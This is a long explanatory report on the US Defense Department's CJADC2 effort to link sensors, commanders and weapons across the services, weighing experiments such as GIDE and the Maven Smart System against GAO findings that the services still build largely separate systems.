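# JADC2 and CJADC2: the Pentagon's effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons across the services

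## What CJADC2 is, and what the 2022 strategy set out to do

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the US Defense Department's concept for sharing data among all the armed services and with allies, so that commanders can decide and act faster than an opponent. Command and control is how a commander exercises authority over assigned forces and directs them to accomplish a mission. It typically includes choosing targets and matching a weapon to each. The domains in which forces operate are land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. "Joint" means the US services acting together, and "combined" means US forces acting with those of other countries. The department called the concept JADC2 until 2023, when it added "Combined" to the name.

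CJADC2 is a concept, not a machine or a program. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon created in 2022 and which runs the concept's main experiments, describes it as "a series of interconnected capabilities" on its overview page, CDAO's *CJADC2*, and rules out a single system. Much of the disagreement about the effort arises because a concept has no delivery date or price.

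### The swivel chair

Eleven combatant commands run US military operations, some by region and some by function, such as transport. The services supply them with forces and systems. In a typical operations center, data from many of these systems appears on many displays, and analysts pick out what matters and type it by hand into another system. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, calls this the "swivel chair" approach in *Defense Command and Control* (2025). Analysts retype the data partly because two feeds may have different classification levels or structure the same kind of information differently.

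The mismatch stems from how the Pentagon buys equipment. Each service wrote requirements for its own missions, ran its own development and accepted contractors' proprietary designs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022), a background report for members of Congress, each service traditionally built its own tactical network, and Army networks could not interface with those of the Navy or Air Force. GAO's *Battle Management* (2023) describes the same problem within a single service. As of January 2023, the Air Force's two fifth-generation fighters, the F-22 and the F-35, could not share information with each other, in part because each had come with its own communication system. Proprietary software interfaces (the access points through which one program requests data from another) can also limit the government's ability to connect new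 applications.

Classification would still limit sharing even if engineers fixed all of those problems. Command and control data tends to be highly classified because it often shows where forces currently are and can reveal how the US located enemy forces. Data at each classification level may be available only on certain networks. A tag such as NOFORN, for "not releasable to foreign nationals", prevents any sharing with allies, and officials find such tags hard to change even when they agree that sharing would serve the US interest. The military departments can classify data, but that authority does not let them move it across classification levels. Officials told GAO that this contributes to some of the largest delays in sharing.

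Commanders have also worked domain by domain. Under joint doctrine, the land, air and maritime commanders each develop a plan from the combatant commander's intent. They have few computer tools for this, and their staffs often coordinate by telephone. Air commanders plan operations 72 to 96 hours ahead. According to the Congressional Research Service, Pentagon officials argued that a future war could leave only hours, minutes or even seconds for a decision. They were thinking of opponents with long-range missiles, electronic warfare and advanced air defenses, especially China and Russia.

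### The job for AI

The Defense Department wants systems to pass data to each other and analysts to work from one picture. In a notional example from GAO, an aircraft identifies a threat and automatically sends real-time data to a carrier strike group, whose commander uses it to order surface ships to strike.

AI is needed because of the volume of data. An algorithm cannot sort data held in a separate system until somebody retypes it, which is the department's main technical argument for connecting systems before automating them. Once the systems share data, software would sort it, identify and track targets, and recommend a weapon for each, whether a missile or a cyber or electronic attack. It would also generate and compare courses of action (the military's term for alternative plans), and the commander would choose among them.

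Pentagon officials have compared JADC2 to Uber. Uber matches riders with drivers by distance, travel time and number of passengers, and JADC2 would match a target with the unit best placed to attack it. But Uber runs on cellular and Wi-Fi networks that no enemy is trying to jam, and its riders and drivers both want to be found. In 2022 the US military still communicated with forces abroad mainly through satellites about 22,200 miles up, which add a time delay and work poorly under electronic attack.

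The Congressional Research Service noted that skeptics had by then raised concerns about jamming, cost, and who would hold authority across domains. Skeptics also asked how much human involvement the military should give up for speed. The military has said it intends to keep humans involved throughout. But a commander may not understand the data or process behind a recommendation, and then it is less clear what the commander's approval adds.

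### From the 2019 goals to the strategy

The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers that sets priorities among joint military needs, defined the goals in July 2019. It wanted a secure environment for sharing data on threats across domains, and a link from headquarters to forces so that the forces could carry out joint decisions faster than an adversary could.

In January 2020 the deputy secretary of defense chartered a cross-functional team to coordinate the work. Its members are senior officers and civilians from the services, the combatant commands, the defense agencies and the Joint Staff. The deputy director of the Joint Staff's communications directorate (J6) first chaired the team and now co-chairs it with the CDAO. By early 2023 the team had seven working groups, one of them on data standards, and five planning teams for high-priority problems. Under its charter,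 the team looks for joint solutions to gaps in command and control, develops frameworks to guide the services, and recommends where money should go, although the services still do most of the buying.

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin signed a classified JADC2 strategy in May 2021. The Department of Defense released a public version, the *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy*, in March 2022. The summary organizes the strategy around three functions.

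"Sense" means discovering, collecting, correlating and sharing data from every domain and source, whether friendly, hostile or neutral. The department planned to do this through a "data fabric", in which data stays in many separate systems and common interfaces let users find, understand and exchange it.

"Make sense" means using the data to understand the situation and predict what the adversary will do. AI and machine learning apply mainly here, along with automatic machine-to-machine transactions that extract and process data directly from the sensors.

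"Act" means making a decision and getting it to the forces that will carry it out. It also covers mission command, in which subordinate commanders know their superior's intent well enough to carry on alone when the links fail. Mission command is important to the strategy because an enemy would presumably attack the links first. It depends on training more than on software.

The department then divided the work into five lines of effort. GAO later published examples of the tasks under each.

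| Line of effort | Aim | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Let forces and partners find and use data from any domain | Publish data in a catalog with common interface specifications |
| Human | Adapt training, doctrine, organizations and authorities to faster decisions | Develop the procedures and legal instruments for using pre-approved authorities |
| Technical | Build resilient networks and shared tools for planning and awareness | Draw up a roadmap for AI and machine learning |
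| Nuclear | Integrate with nuclear command, control and communications "where appropriate" | Identify requirements that complement both nuclear and conventional systems |
| Mission partners | Exchange information with allies | Update sharing agreements to fix gaps in data interoperability |

Under the strategy's human line of effort, the department wanted "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities", meaning that a commander would receive permission in advance to act if a specified event occurred. This may be the most consequential idea in the document. If software cuts analysis from days to minutes, waiting for approval becomes the slow step. But advance permission changes who may decide what, and better data does not settle whether that change is wise. The public text has only one sentence on nuclear forces.

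The strategy also sets out six guiding principles. Four describe the capability itself: department-wide information sharing, layered security, common data standards, and resilience when an enemy disrupts communications. The other two call for the Pentagon to unify its development processes across the department and make them faster.

In the strategy, the department acknowledged that its existing processes "routinely produce domain-specific capabilities" that cannot meet the demands of all-domain operations. It kept those processes but proposed to "overlay" them with a collaborative approach in which everyone who develops command and control systems would treat JADC2 as the unifying guide. The plan relied on coordination to change what the services buy, without taking programs or budgets away from them. The public summary contains no budget, deadlines or list of systems, so readers cannot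 use it to check whether the plan worked.

### The implementation plan

Such details went into a separate, classified implementation plan, which Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed on March 15, 2022. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Release of Joint All-Domain Command and Control Implementation Plan* (2022) only outlines the plan's contents: plans of action, milestones, resource requirements and the organizations responsible for delivery.

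GAO, whose auditors reviewed classified documents, disclosed somewhat more. Each task in the plan has a responsible office, a deliverable for the current fiscal year and, where applicable, a schedule for later years. For instance, the Pentagon's research and engineering office had until the second quarter of fiscal 2022 to deliver standards for machine-to-machine command and control. Officials said they delivered a first version in February 2022, a month before Hicks signed the plan.

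According to the cross-functional team's own documents, almost all the critical tasks were on schedule by August 2022. This meant that offices were producing their deliverables on time, which is weaker evidence of progress than it sounds, because an office can issue a standard on time while the services continue to ignore it. The plan acknowledged that the department had been slow to prioritize joint needs and to give the services incentives to meet them, and that existing development efforts did not follow common data standards.

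Outsiders can check little of this. GAO's 2025 audit lists seven sets of planning documents from the team, starting with a technical architecture from August 2020, but most sets contain classified material. GAO read them and concluded that they gave the department no framework for guiding investments or tracking progress.

### Adding the allies

In May 2023 Lt. Gen. Mary O'Brien, the J6 director, said the department would now use the name CJADC2. The Army and Air Force had used it in a 2020 agreement to build a shared network, as Breaking Defense's *Return of CJADC2* (2023) noted. O'Brien justified reviving the name by arguing that the department could not build a system for US forces alone and then attach allies as a "bolted-on piece". Her staff was already working with the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, on sharing applications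 and data, and with NATO on the technical architecture. *Why ‘JADC2′ needs yet another ‘C,’ according to Pentagon officials* (Demarest, 2023) quoted Margie Palmieri, the CDAO's deputy chief, as saying that sharing with allies "has to be baked into all of our solutions".

Even with good design, who may share data with whom depends on agreements between countries. Combatant command officials told GAO that if, for example, Australia and Japan each had a data-sharing agreement with the US but none with each other, the officials could not put both countries on the same data-sharing network. The US cannot sign the missing agreement on their behalf.

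### From "every sensor" to twelve functions

The department originally promoted the concept as connecting "every sensor-to-every shooter", a shooter being anything that can attack a target. Sharp and Hacker (2023) discussed the plan in *Big Centralization, Small Bets, and the Warfighting Implications of Middling Progress*, a brief for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank. As Sharp and Hacker understood it, the Pentagon would first link selected systems into new networks, and later link all systems in one network, all the time. They supported the aim but thought full integration was probably unattainable. They also quoted Hicks's remark that any two people asked to define JADC2 would probably give different answers.

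The department has since backed away from the second step. A senior Air Force official told GAO that most people now view the idea of connecting every sensor as unrealistic and unhelpful, and GAO describes the aim as connecting "selected" US assets. In briefings from 2020 to 2024, the cross-functional team said that CJADC2 is not a program of record (a formally approved acquisition program with its own line in the defense budget), has no single defined end state, and is not "primarily sensor-to-shooter".

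A more usable definition arrived in October 2024, when the team finished an initial capabilities document, the type of paper in which the Pentagon identifies gaps in what its forces can do and proposes ways to close them. It lists 12 functions that systems under CJADC2 should perform, in four groups:

- Situational awareness across all domains, for example keeping persistent track of a target as time passes and as it moves between domains.
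- Planning, for example generating courses of action and selecting the best.
- Directing forces, for example sending subordinate commanders mission-type orders, which set the aim and leave them to work out the method.
- Operating with allies, for example working their forces' capabilities into the courses of action that a commander considers.

The first three groups correspond roughly to sense, make sense and act, and the fourth to the "combined" in the name. The main change is that a system now contributes by helping a staff do a particular job, even if it links only a few sensors, whereas under the old slogan it contributed by being connected. That is a more attainable goal, and officials in the military departments told GAO that they supported the document. But the functions, as GAO published them, are still loose because they have no thresholds, such as how many targets a system should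 track or how quickly it should produce a plan.

There is no public threshold for judging where the effort stands, and three positions have formed. The first is that experiments have already delivered a working capability. Hicks announced its first version, a "minimum viable capability", in February 2024, according to MilitarySpot's *Hicks Announces Delivery of Initial CJADC2 Capability* (2024). The second is that the services and combatant commands are still building largely separate systems, as GAO found in 2025. The third is that the effort should be rebuilt around one platform and one office. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg opened that option in a memo of March 9, 2026, in which he directed that Palantir's Maven Smart System become a program of record and asked for an assessment of a single CJADC2 program manager, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled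 decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026).

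## The case that experiments have delivered a working capability

Craig Martell, the first head of the CDAO, and Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who set his deadlines, thought the Pentagon could build CJADC2 without first designing all of it. Martell's office would connect existing systems, test the connections every few months with the people who would use them, and keep what worked. Cameron Stanley, who runs the CDAO now, makes much the same argument and can cite a war as evidence.

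Martell told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that his office was putting technology before policy, according to Federal News Network. He reasoned that once commands start exchanging data, they run into the rules that block the exchange, and rising demand for the data gives officials a reason to deal with those rules. He did not want direct authority over what the services build, because he thought that people in the field know their problems best and that the center would impose a "one-size-fits-all solution". He did want some central authority over the interfaces through which data leaves each service, which is a large exception given how much trouble incompatible interfaces already cause.

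### How the experiments work

The main tests are the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE), which began at Northern Command, the combatant command that defends the US homeland. In *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD*, a discussion at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, the officer who started the series recalled that the command normally ran an exercise every 12 to 18 months. GIDE replaced this with a rapid, "failure-seeking" approach. The CDAO revived the series in 2023 and ran four events that year. GAO counted twelve in its 2025 audit.

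Each event takes a particular mission or part of the world. Teams from the services, all 11 combatant commands and allied countries work on it over operational networks with live data, so they meet the format clashes and missing permissions that a simulation could leave out. The CDAO then makes the tools that helped available to users and recommends them for wider adoption, and the next event builds on the results. It groups the objectives into three focus areas:

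- Command collaboration covers data sharing among combatant commands, and tools for judging risk worldwide instead of region by region.
- Joint kill webs are links for finding and attacking targets across domains and services.
- Mission partner integration covers data sharing with allies.

In 2023 the work on kill webs focused on long-range attacks at sea in the Indo-Pacific. Margie Palmieri, then Martell's deputy, described the tests in remarks reported by Breaking Defense. In GIDE 7, the teams digitized targeting data and tested whether it could travel from a combatant command to the unit with the weapon, whether that unit could confirm receipt, and whether the data was good enough to fire on. They repeated the test with more weapons in GIDE 8 that December.

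The experiments also produced a logistics tool. Planners at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used to collect information from operational and logistics planners separately, then combine it in documents and slides to see whether a plan was feasible. The CDAO connected two large data systems so that a planner can see supply problems immediately and adjust the plan. GAO found that some combatant commands had successfully implemented the tool. This is some of the better evidence for the method, because staffs adopted the tool outside the experiment.

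But GAO found that the organizations running such experiments often did not widely share the lessons they gathered, so other units risked solving the same problems again. According to MeriTalk, the CDAO has since launched GIDE X, a series of smaller experiments on integration problems that can keep operators from making full use of the tools. A tool can apparently do well in an experiment and still be hard to use in an ordinary headquarters.

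### The declaration of February 2024

In August 2023 Hicks challenged the CDAO to deliver a "minimum viable capability" for CJADC2 by the end of the year. On February 21, 2024, she told a CDAO symposium that the capability was "real and ready now", low-latency and "extremely reliable". She said she could not reveal where it was or what it was for, for security reasons, and she declined reporters' follow-up questions.

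The Pentagon's software policy does not define a "minimum viable capability", as Breaking Defense pointed out. It does define a minimum viable product, an early version that users try out and comment on, and a "minimum viable capability release", which has to be suitable for operational use. Radha Plumb, Martell's successor, later said that the department chose "capability" over "product" because the term also covered training and procedures. In Breaking Defense's *GIDE goes wide*, she said her own tests were whether operators could use it and whether they wanted to or preferred their old tools. Those are sensible tests, but a tool could pass both while connecting only a small part of the force.

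Palmieri called the capability "largely a connection of existing capabilities". It had two main applications, both in versions that Breaking Defense called "barebones", and used technology from about two dozen companies. Martell said the key partners were "mostly Palantir and Anduril". Palantir makes data-integration software, and Anduril makes drones and the software that coordinates them.

One application, for "global integration", lets the combatant commands and the Joint Staff share intelligence and planning data. The other, the Joint Fires Network, recommends which weapon should attack which target across a theater of war, choosing among options such as land-based missiles, aircraft, submarines and cyberattacks. Budget documents also describe it as a display of current threat information for US and partner forces, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Thomas Browning, the official in charge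 of its development, said in Breaking Defense's *‘Who should shoot who?’* (2024) that even a commander who could see every target would still have to divide them up. Headquarters probably cannot order 5,000 shots one at a time, and if every unit decides for itself, they may all chase the same target.

The two applications were not equally mature. In the written testimony *Statement for the Record*, Martell (2024) described what the department had achieved at GIDE 8 as a capability for global integration. Version 1.0 of the Joint Fires Network had its first experiment only in June 2024, at the multinational Valiant Shield wargames, four months after Hicks's announcement. Browning then promised Indo-Pacific Command a "combat-representative" version by the end of 2024 and a second version in 2025. So the capability that Hicks declared ready seems to have been mainly a way for senior headquarters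 to share plans and a common picture, which is useful but still short of linking sensors to weapons.

Accounts also conflicted on whether anyone could use it. On the day of the announcement, Breaking Defense reported that the military apparently could not, because Congress had not passed a budget for fiscal 2024. Hicks had quoted a combatant commander's warning that the advances he expected from the CDAO were "dead in the water" without the money. But the next day Col. Matthew Strohmeyer, who ran GIDE, said that the combatant commands and the Joint Staff were using the capability "in current real-world operations", though his team could not deliver it at the scale it wanted, according to DefenseScoop's *What’s next for the new CJADC2 minimum viable capability*. Strohmeyer's account is more specific, and it fits Palmieri's remark in January that the office needed the new money to make the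 capability "truly accessible and robust". Most likely a few headquarters had it, and the office could not yet afford to extend it.

### From detection to strike in Maven

Since then the argument has come to rest mostly on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for combining many data feeds on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how a strike runs through it, relying partly on the Pentagon's public demonstrations:

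1. A computer-vision model scans satellite or drone imagery and draws a yellow box around a possible target.
2. An analyst reviews the label and confirms or rejects it.
3. A user selects the target. The software finds aircraft or other weapons in the area and ranks them, using the time each needs to strike, its distance and its fuel.
4. The user chooses one and orders the strike.
5. Drones or other sensors observe the site, and the user sees the result on the same screen.

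Stanley has said that staff previously needed eight or nine systems for this. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Analysts can use a large language model, at first Anthropic's Claude, to query the data in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

The public demonstrations show a shortened version of the work people do. Probasco (2024) explains in *Building the Tech Coalition* that in the version the Army developed, staff also have to narrow the candidates to lawful targets, and a strike request goes up the chain of command for approval. In the second step, an analyst can tell from an image whether the yellow box contains a truck, but an image is much less help in telling what people use a building for, so the analyst may have to trust an existing intelligence record.

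### What the numbers measure

The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a force that deploys at short notice, refined Maven in an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon. The Defense Department says the series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps's headquarters. Soldiers and software developers start with simulations and work up to firing live rounds at practice targets.

The best-known result comes from Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She reported that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven had matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. These methods work well for learning how a unit built its software but provide weak evidence for comparing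 two targeting cells. The Iraq cell was looking for real targets in a war, while the corps was working in exercises. The CSIS article cites the same comparison and adds no second measurement.

Probasco's interviews also gave a small example of the method working. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and the developers quickly improved it. If the exercises had been yearly, the fault might have remained for months. But the repair depended on soldiers noticing the problem, which is harder when they are handling many more targets.

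The corps's targeting team processed 55 targets a day in support of one real operation, and officials told GAO they believed more advanced AI could raise this to 5,000. No test yet supports that ninetyfold increase. Army leaders have also spoken of making 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. In a cell of 20 people, that would give each person 72 seconds per decision.

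The result most directly tied to GIDE comes from Central Command, which told GAO that it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours after adopting data-sharing tools from one of the experiments. GAO did not publish the starting number or the method behind the command's estimate. The command had also adopted some methods from the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Gen. Michael Kurilla, who began those exercises at XVIII Airborne Corps, later took over Central Command and brought parts of Maven with him, according to C4ISRNet.

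The US and Israel began a war with Iran on February 28, 2026. CSIS credits Maven with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what it says was possible before Maven. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports Stanley's total of 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, a third of the opening rate. Militaries usually prepare much of their first day's target list before a war starts, so the 38-day average may be the better guide to what the system can sustain. Neither figure separates Maven's contribution from that of the available aircraft, missiles and crews.

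The claims about speed are harder to interpret. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress that the CDAO's software had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said it had cut the time needed to synchronize targeting from weeks to hours. He may have meant different stages of the work, but he didn't define either one. He nonetheless concluded that the question was no longer whether the technology works but how to extend it to more than three million users.

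Its use is growing. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Stanley's figures from May don't quite fit with this. He reported a fourfold increase in users but a total of only "over 50 thousand". Perhaps the two officials count users differently. Either way, staffs want the system, and by Plumb's test operators seem to prefer it to what they had, which is evidence in its favor.

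These figures measure volume, speed or demand, not the share of strikes that hit a valid target or the share of machine labels that analysts rejected. The limited evidence on quality is mixed. After a trial of software that generates courses of action, a senior officer quoted by the Air Force's 505th Command and Control Wing said that "some were viable and some were not", but expected more careful coding and testing to improve the results.

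The figures are also a poor measure of how well the services are connected, because staffs could put many more targets on one map while most of the systems behind it stay separate. Scarlet Dragon is better evidence. The Navy, Air Force and Space Force have all taken part, and the corps has added sensors and software to Maven that were not in the original design. In one recent exercise, Army artillery troops practiced loading and deploying a rocket launcher from an Air Force transport plane while receiving targeting data through Maven. Two services and an intelligence agency's software worked together on one task, which is what CJADC2 is supposed to make routine. Supply is further behind. Stanley said in September that the department was "really good" at tactical uses but not at connecting its supply chains, which it would need to do in a long war.

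### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave a toll of at least 175 people, most of them children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. US military investigators preliminarily found that the United States was responsible. Sources told Reuters (2026) that outdated targeting data might be the reason, and CNN's sources said the military had believed the site was an Iranian naval base.

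Accounts differ on how the old data came to be used. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the mistake was probably ordinary human error in wartime and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. The newspaper reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. At that stage investigators did not fully understand how the old data had reached Central Command, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026).

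By July, three sources had told CNN that senior officers ignored repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Another official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. In November, Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* added over-reliance on AI to the causes US officials had given the press. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as itself a failure to take all feasible precautions, whatever the software did.

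The full investigation might settle some of this. A general from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April, but the command kept it, according to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent (2026). Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released the findings by November 26.

Most of these accounts agree that the data was outdated, but Maven's part in the strike remains unknown. Even if the officials who blamed human error are right, the strike is a problem for the claim that the capability works. A connected system passes on an old record as fast as a new one, and if the same number of people handle ten times as many targets, each person has less time to check how old a record is. Maven's defenders could fairly reply that the software should make such checks easier, because it can show recent imagery in the same interface as the target. But the investigation that could show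 whether anyone made that check for Minab has not been released. A count of targets struck also does not distinguish the school from a correctly identified target.

### Jamming and attack

Iran is also a weaker opponent than China, which the Pentagon has mainly had in mind. *Pentagon’s CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say* (Demarest, 2024) reports that China is developing its own concept, Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, in which linked sensors and command systems would find an enemy's weaknesses and quickly direct firepower at them. A network that concentrates data from many sources gives such an enemy obvious targets. Hicks called the 2024 capability extremely reliable, but she did not say whether anyone had tried to jam it.

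Stanley told Congress that Iranian drones and missiles targeted commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war. He did not say whether Maven depended on them or slowed down as a result. US forces kept striking targets at a high rate, so the attacks evidently did not stop the campaign. But China could jam satellite links and strike bases at the same time, on a scale Iran could not match.

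Moving the computing closer to the sensor can reduce the dependence on links. In the Smart Sensor project, the CDAO put AI software aboard an MQ-9 Reaper drone to identify objects during flight. The drone then has less need to send full video, so operators can keep track of a target even when communications are poor. The team took the system to the Indo-Pacific in fiscal 2023 for tests and a limited operational assessment. Martell reported useful lessons and said the project still had objectives to address.

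Another approach is to give data more than one route. At Fort Carson, in Colorado, Marines used Maven to exchange data with Army and special forces units over a mesh network, which can send data around a failed link. The Marine Corps says this kept connectivity from being a single point of failure. It was describing its own exercise on American soil, so its account is better evidence that the design can work than that it would survive Chinese jamming.

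The department's plan for the possible loss of a large data center is still mostly unrealized. Stanley described portable data centers of up to one megawatt that could process drone footage and intercepted signals near the front, even when cut off from every network. They are part of a program called AI Arsenal, and in September 2026 Mazol said the department was still trying to get Congress to fund it.

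## The case that the services are still building separately

Although Maven is widely used, each service still decides which radios, networks and command software to buy for its forces. GAO has audited the effort twice and found both times that the department could not show how those purchases add up to a joint capability.

### A concept without a parts list

In January 2023, GAO found that the Defense Department had not decided which existing systems would contribute to JADC2 or which new ones it needed. The cross-functional team had started an inventory of systems with at least half of their planned funding going to command and control. It included radios, data links, sensors and satellite communications. But the military departments interpreted JADC2 differently when they listed their systems, and officials said the inventory might miss relevant work. It could presumably omit a data link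 funded through a fighter program.

The services also started work before there was a joint plan. The Air Force set its first requirements in 2018, three years before Austin signed the strategy. In April 2022 the Joint Requirements Oversight Council directed the departments to conform to a common technical architecture, with standards for exchanging data. But officials from four of the team's working groups told GAO that the departments did not have to carry out the team's recommendations.

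The team's chair disagreed, saying the position had enough authority. If a department refused to cooperate, the chair could take the dispute to a senior forum led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The chair complained instead of having too few staff, and an Air Force assessment recommended adding ten people. The ability to appeal is a real power, but the Army alone had hundreds of relevant development efforts, and a small team could not appeal over many of them.

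### What the combatant commands told GAO

The strongest evidence comes from the combatant commands, which CJADC2 exists largely to serve. GAO interviewed officials at all 11 for its 2025 audit, and officials at several could not explain how their own projects fit the concept. Some officials, including those at Indo-Pacific Command, which would run a war with China, said they needed guidance on what to prioritize because there were so many approaches to the same problems. Air Force officials and some command officials said the cross-functional team's documents had not changed how they thought about command and control.

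The commands were also pursuing their own projects, and GAO complained that the department could not tell how far any of them contributed to CJADC2. Central Command had a "Collaborative Partner Environment" for sharing information with allies, and European Command had a "Mission Partner Environment" for much the same purpose. Northern Command had an AI tool to help staff anticipate threats, and Strategic Command offered a data service to other commands and the military departments. Some of this variety is harmless. Transportation Command's logistics dashboard, for example, does not compete with a targeting network.

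GAO argues that because CJADC2 has no program of its own, it depends on many organizations making separate investments that work together. To do this, they need to know the goal and be able to track the whole effort's progress. GAO adds that each service tends to protect its own programs first when money is tight. In 2023 the team's officials expected their next plans and reviews to identify the contributing systems and measure progress. The team finished two campaign plans, but neither supplied the framework that GAO found missing. GAO welcomed the team's list of 12 functions as a clearer target. Without a framework, though, it expected organizations to keep working "largely in isolation" and the department to achieve CJADC2 more slowly and inefficiently, "if at all".

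This evidence is about management. GAO's auditors read documents and interviewed officials but did not test whether particular systems could exchange data. A command whose staff cannot explain their place in CJADC2 may still share data well.

GAO also treated joining separate efforts "after-the-fact" as a weakness, although the CDAO's logistics tool came about that way. GAO and Martell disagree partly about whether it is cheaper to agree on standards early or to repair mismatches later. Martell's approach seems reasonable for software that a team can update every few weeks, but it is much less attractive for a radio built into an aircraft.

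### The risk of partial success

Sharp and Hacker also expected trouble, but for different reasons. They thought "middling progress" was the most likely outcome however the Pentagon organized or funded the work, because similar efforts had produced mixed results and the services differ so much in scale. The Air Force would have to upgrade over 940 aircraft to equip all its active combat fighters, while the Army would have to upgrade more than 1,200 vehicles to equip just one of its 11 armored brigades.

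A half-finished network can be dangerous because some units will have the new equipment while others still rely on the old. In 1994, Air Force F-15s over northern Iraq shot down two Army helicopters whose radios were incompatible with their own. In Afghanistan in 2014, a B-1 bomber was involved in a fatal friendly-fire strike; its targeting pod could not detect the infrared beacons that US special forces used to identify themselves. Sharp and Hacker therefore wanted the department to model partial failure as carefully as success.

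Sharp and Hacker were less critical of the services than GAO was. Only the services have the legal authority and expertise to equip their own forces, and Sharp and Hacker considered some early disorder useful for innovation. They wanted experiments to go further before any central authority dictated results. That was a fair defense of new projects in 2023, but it weakens with each year a project continues without delivering anything.

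### The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System

The Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS) began as a replacement for the E-3, an aging radar and command aircraft. It grew into a planned data network for Air Force and Space Force sensors, systems and weapons. By January 2023 the Air Force had allocated nearly $600 million to it but, according to GAO, had delivered no new capability. GAO partly blamed changes in plans and management. The Air Force had just reorganized the program's leadership for the third time since 2018.

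ABMS then had two main projects. The first, Capability Release 1, showed that connecting existing aircraft was difficult even within one service. The Air Force planned to put a communications system on KC-46 refueling tankers to pass F-35 sensor data to command centers on the ground. Problems with the F-35's data links delayed the first two prototypes by almost a year, to fiscal 2024. The original plan also included the F-22, but the program office dropped it, partly because the Air Force expected to rely less on that fighter.

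The second project, Cloud-Based Command and Control, combines air defense data for the commands that protect North America. The Air Force planned for it to replace one old system and draw on three others, with a first operational version due in September 2023. Eight months beforehand, the service had not decided what that version would do. Its cost estimators put the project at $338.4 million through fiscal 2025 but warned that they could hardly estimate the cost of software whose functions were still undefined.

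This second project is more joint than the F-35 link, since its users include a US combatant command and the US-Canadian air defense command. The F-35 link mostly connects parts of the Air Force to each other. ABMS as a whole is also meant to use the Space Force's "transport layer", a planned constellation of hundreds of low-orbit satellites for sending command data around the world.

By 2025 the Air Force had made ABMS part of a wider effort, the Department of the Air Force Battle Network. GAO found that it was still unclear how much this and the other services' efforts contributed to CJADC2. However, GAO's earlier finding that ABMS had delivered nothing is almost four years old and came before either project's first delivery was due. It is good evidence of a slow start, but it doesn't show much about what the network can do in late 2026.

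### The Army's experiments and its new network

The Army's experiments are better evidence that the services can exchange data. The Army began Project Convergence in 2020 to test its own technology, including AI that analyzed sensor data. In 2021 it added Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force systems, and for 2022 it planned to include over 250 technologies from the US services and allies. At the 2021 event, the Army's air defense command system passed data from an F-35 to an artillery system, according to a Breaking Defense article cited by Sharp and Hacker. The Pentagon had promised this kind of link, but engineers can prepare one for an experiment years before ordinary units have the equipment to use it.

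The Army now wants to give ordinary units that equipment through Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). It has four layers:

- Transport carries the data, for example over satellite links.
- Infrastructure supplies the computing, including servers that work near the front.
- The data layer lets sensors, weapons and software from different companies exchange information.
- Applications are the programs that commanders and staffs use.

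Anduril and Lockheed Martin developed competing versions of the Army's next-generation command and control system for nearly a year while two divisions experimented with the technology. The Army chose Anduril's data layer in June 2026 (Lawrence, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, 2026). It next aimed to link two divisions by the end of 2026 (Williams, *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year’s end*, 2026).

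The Army has started fielding NGC2, but only in part. III Armored Corps, in Texas, began receiving the transport and infrastructure layers in September 2026, according to *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026). They replace a network that the Army started issuing in 2004. The corps should be able to move data more easily, but it will get the data and application layers later, and those provide most of the functions that CJADC2 is meant to deliver. I Corps, which is responsible for the Pacific, was due to get all four layers, starting with software in October.

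In July the Army tested NGC2 in the Mojave Desert during Project Convergence Capstone 6. Senior leaders called the test a success but conceded that the hardware performed poorly in the heat. Soldiers cooled it with T-shirts soaked in ice water. Lawrence also noted that the soldiers had a new set of drones that were not connected to NGC2 at the time. Engineers can probably fix the overheating. The unconnected drones are more worrying for CJADC2 because they suggest that even one service can buy new sensors faster than it connects them.

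In the final version of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization bill, lawmakers had already withheld half of the NGC2 money until the Army supplied more details, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding*.

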